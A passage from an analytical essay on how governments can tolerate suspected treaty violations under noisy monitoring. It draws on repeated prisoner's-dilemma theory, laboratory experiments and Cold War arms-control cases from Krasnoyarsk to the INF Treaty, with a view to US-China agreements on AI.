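|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps to the limit | keeps to the limit | 2, 2 |
| 2 | cheats by mistake | keeps to the limit | 3, −1 |
| 3 | keeps to the limit | cheats | −1, 3 |
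| 4 | cheats | keeps to the limit | 3, −1 |
| 5 | keeps to the limit | cheats | −1, 3 |

In round 3, B copies A's mistake and cheats, while A copies B's restraint and complies. They then switch roles every round, so each averages a payoff of 1 a round instead of 2. The same thing happens if A complied in round 2 but B's intelligence service wrongly reported that A had cheated.

A second mistake ends the alternation. If the side whose turn it is to cheat holds back by mistake, both return to restraint, but if the side whose turn it is to hold back cheats, both keep cheating until the next mistake. With rare random mistakes, the two sides end up spending a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, so each averages (2 + 3 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who chose their moves by tossing a coin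 would do just as well.

*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that this damage occurs however low the error rate is. Rarer errors only delay it. If each side errs with probability ε in every round, the average payoff t rounds after a round of mutual restraint is 1 + (1 − 2ε)^t. At a 5% error rate, half of the fall from 2 to 1 happens within seven rounds. At 1%, it takes about 35 rounds, which may be longer than the contest lasts.

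### Generosity and its ceiling

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. A player of generous tit for tat always answers restraint with restraint, and forgives a certain share of apparent defections, chosen at random, by answering them with restraint too. In the standard example with 5% errors, forgiving one defection in ten raises the long-run average payoff from 1 to 1.47, and forgiving one in three raises it to 1.75.

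Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in a 1992 simulation that generosity could also spread. They began with 100 strategies in equal numbers and let the successful ones multiply. Strategies that nearly always cheated did well at first, until they had few cooperators left to exploit. A strategy close to tit for tat then took over, and generous tit for tat eventually replaced it.

Too much generosity makes cheating profitable. The largest share of defections that a player can safely forgive is the smaller of

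1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

T is the payoff from cheating alone, R from mutual restraint, P from mutual cheating and S from being cheated. The first expression ensures that a state does not benefit from a single violation. A cheater gains T − R, but unless the other side forgives it, it gets S instead of R when it returns to restraint in the next round. The second ensures that a rival that always cheats averages no more than R. Such a rival gets T whenever the other side forgives it and P otherwise. In the standard example, both expressions equal 2/3.

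The formula assumes very patient players. With less patience, the ceiling falls to 63% at δ = 0.9 and 33% at δ = 0.5. At δ = 1/3, a government that responds for only one round at a time should not forgive any apparent cheating.

The formula also assumes that errors are very rare. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give a version for noisy signals. If each signal is wrong with probability ε, a player must be less likely to cooperate after a bad signal than after a good one by

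cost of restraint/(δ × (1 − 2ε) × benefit to the other side).

In the standard example, restraint lowers a government's payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 3. If 10% of signals are wrong, a government must be at least 46 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one to make restraint worthwhile for its rival. A government that always cooperates after a good signal can therefore forgive at most 54% of bad ones. If 20% of signals are wrong, it can forgive only 38%. If each side instead has an alarm that misses half of all violations and sounds falsely in 10% of rounds, a government can forgive only about 7% of alarms.

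A government with poor evidence therefore faces the most false alarms but can safely forgive the least. People seem to do the opposite, becoming more lenient when evidence is weaker. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama in which players reacted less strongly to less accurate signals. That is a natural reaction, but a rival who expects it has more reason to cheat.

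### Contrition and "win-stay, lose-shift"

A player of contrite tit for tat accepts punishment for its own mistakes. If A cheats by accident in round 2, B retaliates in round 3, and A keeps to the limit in round 4 instead of hitting back. The dispute ends after two rounds and lowers each side's payoff by 2. A rival can't exploit this rule the way it can exploit generosity, because every real violation still brings retaliation.

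Contrition works only if A knows that it made a mistake. If B retaliates after a false alarm, A sees unprovoked cheating and retaliates in turn. B believes its own response was justified, so it treats A's retaliation as a new offence, and the two begin taking turns retaliating again. Contrition would therefore help after an accident that both governments recognise, but not when one intelligence service has misread a satellite image.

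A player using "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last move if it earned 2 or 3 and changes it if it earned 0 or −1, regardless of who was at fault. When A cheats by mistake in round 2, A earns 3 and cheats again, while B earns −1 and switches to cheating. Both then earn 0 in round 3, so both switch back to restraint in round 4. The mistake lowers A's total by 1 and B's by 5.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* that this strategy did unexpectedly well in simulated evolution. Imhof and colleagues later proved that it prevails in a population of four simple strategies if the benefit of cooperation is more than twice the cost and errors are rare. However, a state using it against a rival that always cheats returns to restraint every second round. In the standard example, the cheater's average payoff is 1.5 per round and the other side's is −0.5.

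This rule also fails when the players move in turn, as governments often do. If A cheats by mistake, B responds by cheating. A is now doing badly, so it returns to restraint, but B has just done well, so it cheats again. A then goes back to cheating. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that neither this rule nor tit for tat can recover from a mistake when players take turns.

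How well each repair works also depends on the other players' strategies. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous tit for tat was highly effective against strategies that made no allowance for errors. Contrite tit for tat did even better against strategies that had adapted to errors. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on how to treat mistakes in AI, so generosity may be more useful at first, and contrition may become more useful once both have procedures for admitting accidents.

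### What people do when moves go wrong

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied how people handle such errors, using 384 subjects at a Harvard laboratory. Pairs played the prisoner's dilemma with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one (close to δ = 0.9). In most sessions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. Cooperating gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times what the player gave up, compared with 3 times in the standard example.

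The table shows behaviour in the last four games of each session. The final column gives the share of rounds in which players who had stopped cooperating after meeting a defection resumed cooperation.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Moves that were cooperative | Returned to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 32% |
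| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 19% |

Cooperation was lowest at a ratio of 1.5, where theory predicts that everyone will cheat. At the three higher ratios, players left about two-thirds of first defections unpunished when one move in eight went wrong. At a ratio of 4 without errors, they left 42% unpunished. Many explained that they had attributed a first defection to chance.

Leniency was profitable when cooperation was valuable enough. At a ratio of 4, the most profitable strategy in use was "tit for two tats", which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Constant cheating earned 29% less, and refusing ever to cooperate again after one defection earned 19% less. Plain tit for tat earned only 2% less, probably because many of its partners were lenient enough to end the cycle of retaliation. At a ratio of 1.5, constant cheating earned the most, and tit for two tats earned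 less than half as much.

Lenient strategies were not always forgiving. At a ratio of 2, the best strategy players used waited for two bad rounds in a row and then never cooperated again. At 2.5, the best strategy also waited for two defections, but it punished for two rounds and then gave the partner another chance. Cooperation was worth more at the higher ratio, so players had more reason to restore it.

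At a ratio of 4, 16% of subjects cheated in more than 85% of their rounds, although this earned them much less. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber suggested that these players tried cooperation too rarely to learn that it would earn them more. A government that is certain its rival always cheats can make the same mistake, because if it never shows restraint, it never sees how the rival would respond.

FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists a 2016 replication of the experiment by Camerer and colleagues as successful in its atlas of replications. This means the replication showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. That supports the basic result but does not confirm every estimate of which strategies people used.

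### Seeing intentions and sharing evidence

In *It's the thought that counts* (2013, revised 2015), Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber repeated the experiment with one change: the computer still reversed one move in eight, but players could now see what their partner had intended. Cooperation rose to the level seen in games without errors, and more than two-thirds of subjects used strategies that ignored the actual outcome. Subjects also used simpler strategies with shorter memories than in the earlier experiment, and were no more likely to let a first defection pass. Much of the leniency in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from players trying to work out what their partner had meant.

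The rest took outcomes into account in different ways. When cooperation was worth four times its cost, about 19% punished only partners who had both meant to cheat and done so. When it was worth 1.5 times its cost, about 15% also punished partners who had meant to cooperate and failed. A government whose AI system malfunctions might expect more understanding from a rival that gains a lot from the agreement.

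Players in this experiment knew that the computer reported intentions truthfully. A government accused of cheating will say it was an accident whether or not it was, so its word alone won't have the same effect. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as computer logs or the prosecution of those responsible, would come closer.

Aoyagi and colleagues compared three kinds of monitoring with 206 subjects at New York University. In the first, players saw each other's moves. In the second, both players saw a signal about each player's move, and each signal was wrong 10% of the time. In the third, each player saw only the signal about the other's move. There was always a 90% chance of another round, and cooperation was worth 3.8 times its cost. Players cooperated in 58% of moves when both saw the same signals, and in 46% under each of the other two kinds of monitoring.

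Private evidence thus did less harm than theory suggests. Players' strategies differed more than their cooperation rates did. According to the published version of the study (2019), strategies under imperfect monitoring were more complex and more lenient. In the 2015 version, players with private signals forgave less than players with shared ones. This may be because a player who cannot see what the other has seen does not know whether a punishment is over, which is another reason for governments to compare evidence.

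### Four kinds of tolerance

A government can tolerate apparent cheating by waiting for a second sign before punishing, punishing less than the offence warrants, punishing only briefly, or ignoring small breaches. Waiting or ignoring small breaches makes sense when a rival mostly complies but its conduct is hard to read. Light or brief punishment is better against a rival that probes for weakness, because each breach discovered is still punished.

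Waiting for a second alarm greatly reduces needless conflict. If an alarm sounds falsely in 10% of rounds, a government that responds to every alarm punishes an innocent rival about once every ten rounds. If it waits for alarms in two successive rounds, it takes 110 rounds on average to make that mistake. Waiting also slows detection. If the alarm catches half of all violations, a rival that cheats constantly takes two rounds on average to set it off once and six to set it off twice in a row.

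A probing rival can gain more by cheating intermittently than by cheating constantly. If it cheats every other round, tit for two tats never retaliates, even with perfect monitoring. In the standard example, the rival then averages 2.5 and the tolerant side 0.5. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber calculated that at the three higher ratios, some strategies that opened by cheating would have earned slightly more than any strategy their subjects used. A government with a staff of analysts might look for such strategies.

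A running count is harder to exploit. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a rule that keeps cooperating as long as the number of apparent defections is less than two standard deviations above what the error rate predicts. With a 10% error rate, a government would expect two false signs of cheating in 20 rounds of restraint and tolerate up to four. It would soon catch a rival that cheated every other round. But a rival that knew the rule could still cheat occasionally and have the violations mistaken for errors.

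A state that punishes less than the offence still responds every time, but on a smaller scale. If two governments match every breach in full, an accidental breach of 10 units can set off an endless series of 10-unit responses. If each response is 80% as large as the breach before it, the responses shrink to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on, and the eleventh is below 1. Smaller responses end the quarrel sooner but deter less. If payoffs in the standard example grow in proportion to the breach and cheating is always visible, a response must be at least 37% as large as the offence to make cheating unprofitable.

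Klapwijk and Van Lange (2009), in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, tested a similar idea by having participants exchange parcels with a partner who followed a set strategy. Errors sometimes made the partner seem less cooperative than intended. Partners who returned slightly more than they received preserved trust and cooperation better than those who returned exactly as much. Governments would find "slightly more" harder to judge, because they have no common unit for comparing a secret training run with a suspended trade concession.

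A brief punishment can be severe, but both sides know when it will end. The fixed-length price wars in Green and Porter's model work this way. If the punishment takes away more than a rival gained by cheating, the rival loses by probing, and a false accusation does limited harm. But when errors are frequent, short punishments add up. In the earlier alarm example, the two sides raced for two rounds after each alarm, and so spent one round in six racing although nobody had cheated. Waiting for a second sign of cheating before each punishment would reduce that waste.

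A state can forgive breaches below a certain size instead of a certain number of breaches. This suits measurements that fluctuate, such as a data centre's electricity use. Aoyagi and Fréchette found in a 2009 experiment that players did this without instruction. As a shared signal became noisier, they waited for a worse reading before they punished.

This is the easiest kind of tolerance for a probing rival to exploit, because it can keep every breach just below the threshold. If a government overlooks anything up to 5% above a cap on computing power, the real cap is 5% higher. That may do little harm, but if each year's excess becomes the starting point for the next, the rival will be 63% above the original cap after ten years. The government can prevent this by measuring every breach against the original cap.

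### What does not carry over to governments

The students in these experiments had very little to lose. In the first Harvard study, they earned an average of $22 for about 90 minutes, and the worst result in any round cost a player two points, or less than seven cents. Both players also faced the same payoffs, whereas a government that lets a first violation pass may suffer far more than its rival would in the same position. A rule that is reasonable for Washington may therefore be reckless for Beijing, or the reverse.

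Whether a government should forgive an alarm can depend on how much harm a real violation would do. Suppose it thinks its rival cheats in 5% of rounds, and its alarm catches half of all violations but also goes off in 10% of compliant rounds. About four alarms in five will then be false. If the government loses 4 units by responding to a false alarm, and would prevent all the harm by responding to a real one, it should let an alarm pass only if a real violation would do it less than about 15 units of harm. It can be lenient about an ordinary breach that would do 3 units of harm, but not about one that would do 50.

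Players also had plenty of practice. At a ratio of 4 with one move in eight going wrong, the average subject played about 11 games of eight rounds each, always with a new partner, and knew the exact error rate. After every game, Aoyagi and colleagues showed subjects everything both players had done and seen. Governments learn about a rival's past conduct slowly and often never learn the truth. With 10% errors, even the running count needs at least 12 observations for its statistics to be reliable. If a round lasts a year, collecting them would take longer than many people expect the AI contest to last.

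Governments' errors may also be biased and correlated. An intelligence service that distrusts its rival can misread one ambiguous sign after another in the same direction, as in Downs and Rocke's simulations. A second alarm from the same service then adds little evidence. Waiting for a second sign would protect an innocent rival better if that sign had to come from a different kind of source, such as an inspector's report after a satellite image.

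Governments have one advantage over the students because they can talk to each other. They can consult before they retaliate, and a government can practise contrition by admitting an accident and accepting the penalty, even if its rival did not see what happened.

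## What happened when governments put up with suspected violations

The United States suspected the Soviet Union, and later Russia, of breaking many arms agreements, but often kept to those agreements for years anyway. If tolerance invites cheating, small breaches in these cases should have grown into larger ones, whereas they should have stopped or done little harm if tolerance preserves cooperation.

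### A private place to complain

The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers and missile defences in the 1972 SALT I agreements, which also provided for a body to hear complaints, the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The SCC met in Geneva at least twice a year, with one commissioner from each side and a staff of diplomats, military officers and technical experts. Neither side was supposed to publish the proceedings without the other's consent. In Washington, intelligence and policy officials reviewed the evidence before the president decided whether to complain.

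The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of eight American and six Soviet complaints. Some were false alarms. In 1973, American intelligence found new silos at Soviet missile bases, which would have broken the agreement if they held missiles. The Soviet Union said they were control posts. The United States kept watching, concluded that they were, and closed the matter in early 1977.

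In 1973 and 1974, a Soviet air defence radar appeared to be tracking long-range missiles in flight, possibly as a first step towards an illegal missile defence. The United States complained privately. The Soviet commissioner denied the activity, but it stopped soon after the complaint. Because the complaint was private, Moscow could stop without embarrassment. It may also have stopped because it already had the data it wanted.

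In early 1976, the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling the old launchers it had to give up in exchange for new ones on submarines. Before the United States could complain, it admitted that 41 had not been fully dismantled and promised to finish by 1 June. It also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers start sea trials until then. It kept both promises, much as a player of contrite tit for tat would.

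The United States also gave way to a Soviet complaint. It had been covering missile silos with shelters of about 2,700 square feet to keep out the weather during construction work. The Soviet Union objected that the shelters blocked its satellites' view. The United States denied any breach but cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

The SS-19, a new Soviet missile, was much larger than the United States had expected a "light" missile to be, but American negotiators had never persuaded Moscow to accept a definition of the term. The commission could not supply one, so the two governments had to settle the matter in the SALT II talks. Halsted's claim in *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* that the commission had resolved all 14 complaints satisfactorily is therefore too generous.

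Critics thought the commission excused cheating. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, called it "an Orwellian memory hole into which our concerns have been dumped". Because the meetings were secret, the public could not tell whether officials had pressed a complaint or dropped it. The critics also counted violations differently. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Senate that Moscow had exploited loopholes in SALT I but committed no clear-cut violation, according to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*. A few years later, a presidential advisory panel alleged "material breaches" of half of 26 agreements, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*.

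Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the senators that meeting in private allowed the two sides to clear up ambiguous signs before outsiders declared the treaty dead. But he warned that delaying a complaint could encourage Moscow to test American resolve. Halsted, formerly of the US arms control agency, said that Weinberger later ordered the American commissioner to accuse the Soviets rather than explore questionable practices with them. If so, the commission could no longer separate false alarms from real breaches.

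### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Most complaints in the 1970s were about minor matters. A more serious one concerned the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the part of SALT I that prohibited nationwide missile defences. The treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A large radar in the interior might guide defensive missiles, and since it would take years to build, the other side could see from its construction that a prohibited defence was coming.

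In July 1983, American analysts identified such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. An imagery report held by the CIA estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Moscow could not hide a building 30 storeys high, so it disguised the radar's purpose, saying it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

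American officials disagreed about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported that the Pentagon saw it as a possible first step towards a nationwide defence, while CIA officials thought it could give early warning of an attack. Soviet sources support the CIA's view. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) traced the radar to a 1979 plan to close a gap in coverage to the north-east. Two former Soviet officials quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) said the defence minister and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk to save money, because a legal site in the far north would have had brutal weather and no infrastructure.

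The gap mattered little because, as Podvig noted, the only American missiles able to exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and were unsuited to a disarming first strike. Moscow had broken a central rule of the treaty for a small gain. Many of those who correctly accused it of a breach were wrong about its motive.

The United States complained in the SCC and through other channels, and from 1984 Reagan accused Moscow publicly, but he did not withdraw from the treaty. In July 1988, his advisers debated whether to declare a "material breach", which would have allowed the United States to suspend some or all of its obligations. Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* shows that no agency wanted to suspend anything. Opponents of a declaration argued that announcing a breach and then doing nothing would look weak, a difficulty Iklé had predicted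 in 1961. Reagan decided against the declaration. According to the State Department, he wrote in his diary two days before leaving office that there was no time to make one.

Washington instead withheld a new treaty on strategic weapons, which Moscow wanted. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) ruled out any such treaty until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar, and freezing construction would not be enough.

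Moscow retreated slowly. In December 1986, Katayev, a Communist Party arms specialist, acknowledged in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty (Katayev 1986). In September 1987, a Soviet physicist brought members of Congress to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs, and the following month Gorbachev announced a pause in construction. In a November memo, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), six senior officials suggested trading the radar for concessions. One idea was for both sides to mothball disputed radars, including American ones in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, the Soviet Union would dismantle its equipment if both sides promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years.

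Gorbachev dropped all conditions in September 1989. A month later, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. In *The Glasnost tours*, Hoffman (2010) called that explanation dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memo. Dismantling was under way by May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990). The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty cutting strategic weapons in July 1991.

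Suppose keeping the radar was worth 0.2 a round to Moscow and a new treaty was worth 1. If Washington had signed anyway, Moscow would have had both. Since Washington refused to sign while Moscow kept the radar, Moscow could gain 0.8 a round by giving it up. Withholding a treaty puts pressure on the accused government without a return to racing, but the accuser goes without the treaty too, and the pressure fails if the accused government does not want one.

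Asia Times credits steady pressure under Reagan and George H. W. Bush. But pressure alone had achieved little before Gorbachev came to power, and he badly wanted a strategic arms treaty. Still, American restraint did not lead to the worst outcome the critics feared, as the Soviet Union never finished the radar or built a nationwide defence.

### When the accusation was doubtful

In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused Soviet-backed forces of using fungal poisons against resistance fighters and villagers in Laos and Cambodia (Meselson and Perry Robinson, *The Yellow Rain Affair*). Refugees described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people ill. American officials also had samples in which laboratories had reported toxins.

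Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues concluded that yellow rain was bee droppings. They found that the yellow spots consisted largely of hollow pollen grains, which giant Asian honeybees excrete after digesting the protein inside. According to the magazine Distillations, the team also found that toxin levels were not significantly higher in the spots than on other plants in the region.

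The United States never withdrew its charge against Moscow, although the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker noted that it had apparently dropped similar claims about Afghanistan. Gary Crocker, who led the American investigation, remained convinced that the attacks had happened, according to ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021). Bee droppings explain the main physical evidence better than a weapon does, though they do not explain every illness that refugees reported. A government that had punished Moscow on this evidence would probably have punished it for something it had not done.

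A second accusation rested on a measurement error. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves. As an approximation,

magnitude = constant + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield).

The constant used to convert seismic magnitude into yield depends on the rock beneath the test site. Hot rock beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. If the same explosion measures 0.3 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan, an analyst who uses the Nevada constant will overestimate the yield of a Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 100 kilotons would then appear to be 250 kilotons.

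*Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* confirmed a large difference of this kind between the two sites, using tests from 1976 to 1982. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that failing to allow for it had led to incorrect claims of cheating. Reagan said only that Moscow had "likely violated" the treaty, in *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

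The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Soviets nearly doubled the size of their nuclear tests within a year after Washington revised its method and halved its estimates of how large those tests were. This would be a good example of tolerance inviting more cheating if the new tests exceeded the treaty's limit. But if the revised estimates were right, the earlier tests had been well below the limit, and Moscow could legally conduct larger ones. Better measurement did more for the agreement than punishment or tolerance could have. In 1988, the two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they ratified the treaty with stronger verification.

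### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The strongest evidence against tolerating suspected violations comes from the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States had already ended its own offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s. It employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

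Western governments had one good chance to discover the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists, including Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. Meselson later led a team that disproved it by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

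Throughout the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but it stayed in the convention and did not revive its own weapons programme. It learned how large the Soviet programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British governments then complained privately, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev, and in 1991 sent teams to several laboratories, where they met evasion and denials. Yeltsin ordered the programme to end in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and American officials have since accused it of keeping an offensive programme.

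The Soviet biological weapons programme was already growing before the West had many suspected violations to overlook, so American forbearance did not create it. But forbearance did not stop it either, and Soviet leaders had little reason to expect to be caught. Many Soviet scientists also believed that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he changed his mind only when he toured abandoned American facilities in December 1991. More openness might therefore have weakened one justification for the programme. The United States avoided the worst consequences because its nuclear weapons could still deter an attack, which limited what the Soviet Union could gain from its violation.

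### Restraint without a treaty in force

The pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 had no inspections, and some Americans suspected the Soviet Union of secretly testing underground. They had no good evidence, and nothing made public since has confirmed the suspicion. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but he did not resume it. During the pause, American scientists secretly carried out dozens of experiments with nuclear yields so small that the US government did not count them as tests, though the Soviet government might have.

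The pause ended openly when Khrushchev announced in late August 1961 that the Soviet Union would resume testing. The tests began on 1 September. The Soviet Union had prepared in secret, and it exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric ones. Kennedy said in 1962 that he would not offer another uninspected pause. His 1963 pledge not to test covered only the atmosphere, where the United States could detect tests from a distance.

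The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979, but it never came into force because the Senate did not approve it. Carter promised in 1980 to observe it if Moscow did, and Reagan made a similar promise in 1982, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan later accused the Soviet Union of deploying a forbidden new missile, the SS-25. Moscow replied that it was a permitted modernisation of an older missile. Reagan nevertheless dismantled a missile submarine in 1985 to stay within the limits and give Moscow more time.

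Reagan gave up on the limits in May 1986. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he also complained that they had allowed a build-up. When the two sides signed, the United States had 550 launchers for land-based missiles with several warheads and the Soviet Union had about 600, but the limits allowed each side 820. The number of Soviet warheads had grown from about 7,000 to over 9,000. Six years of mutual observance are therefore weaker evidence of restraint than they appear, because the limits demanded little from either side.

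Reagan's military advisers did not want an expensive response, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed paying for one with money planned for modernisation (Crowe, *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, 1985). The United States exceeded the SALT II limit in November 1986 by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being. A year later, the two countries signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so ending one agreement did not prevent the next.

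In the autumn of 1991, Bush and Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from ships and army units. Neither allowed inspections. Both countries made large withdrawals, but American officials later said that Russia had not done everything it promised, especially with weapons for ground forces. The United States protested but did not pursue the matter further. It had wanted to retire many of its own weapons anyway and feared that the collapsing Soviet Union might lose control of its arsenal, so even partial compliance left the United States better off.

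### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia tested a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in a way that made the violation hard to prove. The treaty let countries test missiles intended for ships or aircraft from fixed launchers on land. According to Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

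The Obama administration complained privately in 2013, and publicly in 2014, that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It stayed in the treaty and kept talking to Russia, but kept much of its evidence secret to protect its sources. Russia denied the violation and began deploying the disputed missile around the end of 2016. In early 2019, it displayed a launch canister and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. It also accused the United States of violations, including placing missile defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

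Later events support the American charge. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

This case fits the warning that patience invites further cheating, since Russia moved from testing the missile to deploying it while Washington complained. But Russia may have decided to deploy it before the complaints began. Michael Krepon of Arms Control Wonk suspected that Russia's generals had never accepted the treaty and wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away. If so, a quicker American exit would have given them what they wanted sooner. Leaving also suited Washington, because China had never joined the treaty and was free to build the missiles it banned. The exit was therefore a poor punishment, and afterward neither country had to give up anything.

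### What separates the cases

The table compares five cases in which one side clearly broke a promise or abandoned its restraint.

| Case | Likely gain | What it hid | Could it be undone? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late dismantling of launchers, 1976 | Very small | Nothing for long | Yes | Admitted and corrected |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Small | Purpose | Yes | Dismantled |
| Biological weapons | Large in a war | Almost everything | Partly | Continued for about 20 years |
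| Resumption of nuclear tests, 1961 | Moderate | Preparations | No | Both sides resumed |
| 9M729 missile | Moderate | Range | Yes, but Russia refused | Treaty ended |

Tolerance worked best when the violator stood to gain little and the accuser could keep watching. The United States could tolerate the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years because satellites would have shown any attempt to complete a nationwide missile defence. It had no such reassurance about biological weapons, so its patience there came more from not knowing what was happening than from a deliberate policy.

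A breach is also easier to forgive if the offender can reverse it. Workers can demolish a radar, but Soviet scientists kept what they had learned from the 1961 tests. A secretly trained AI model is more like the tests, because its owner could promise to delete it but still keep a copy.

Private complaints made it easier for the accused to back down, as with the air defence radar in the 1970s. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the Krasnoyarsk dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to get an admission that the Russians were determined not to make. A public charge can also make it harder for the accuser to back down, which may be why Washington never retracted its yellow rain accusation. But private complaints did not persuade Russia to give up the 9M729 missile, and public pressure over Krasnoyarsk eventually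 succeeded.

These cases cannot prove a rule. If each of the four features (gain, concealment, publicity and reversibility) is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. The cases also leave out any cheating that nobody discovered, which makes both compliance and detection look better than they were. Governments tend to tolerate breaches they already consider harmless, so tolerance may have little to do with a good outcome. The Krasnoyarsk admission, the 1991 withdrawals and the first visits to Soviet biological laboratories also all took place under Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West more than his predecessors had.

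## What limited promises between Washington and Beijing have achieved

The United States and China have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting their weapons, so they have not had compliance disputes like those between Washington and Moscow over silos and radars. They have made smaller promises about warships, hotlines and hacking, and since 2024 about AI. The older promises show how each government behaves when a promise becomes inconvenient to keep.

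### Rules for ships and aircraft

In January 1998, the American and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which committed their armed forces to regular meetings on safety at sea. Unlike the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, it contained no rules of conduct, so officers could discuss an incident but could not cite a clause the other side had broken.

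The 1998 agreement faced its first serious test on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Diplomats rather than naval officers negotiated their release. The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September. By then they were arguing more about whether the American plane had any right to be there than about who had flown badly.

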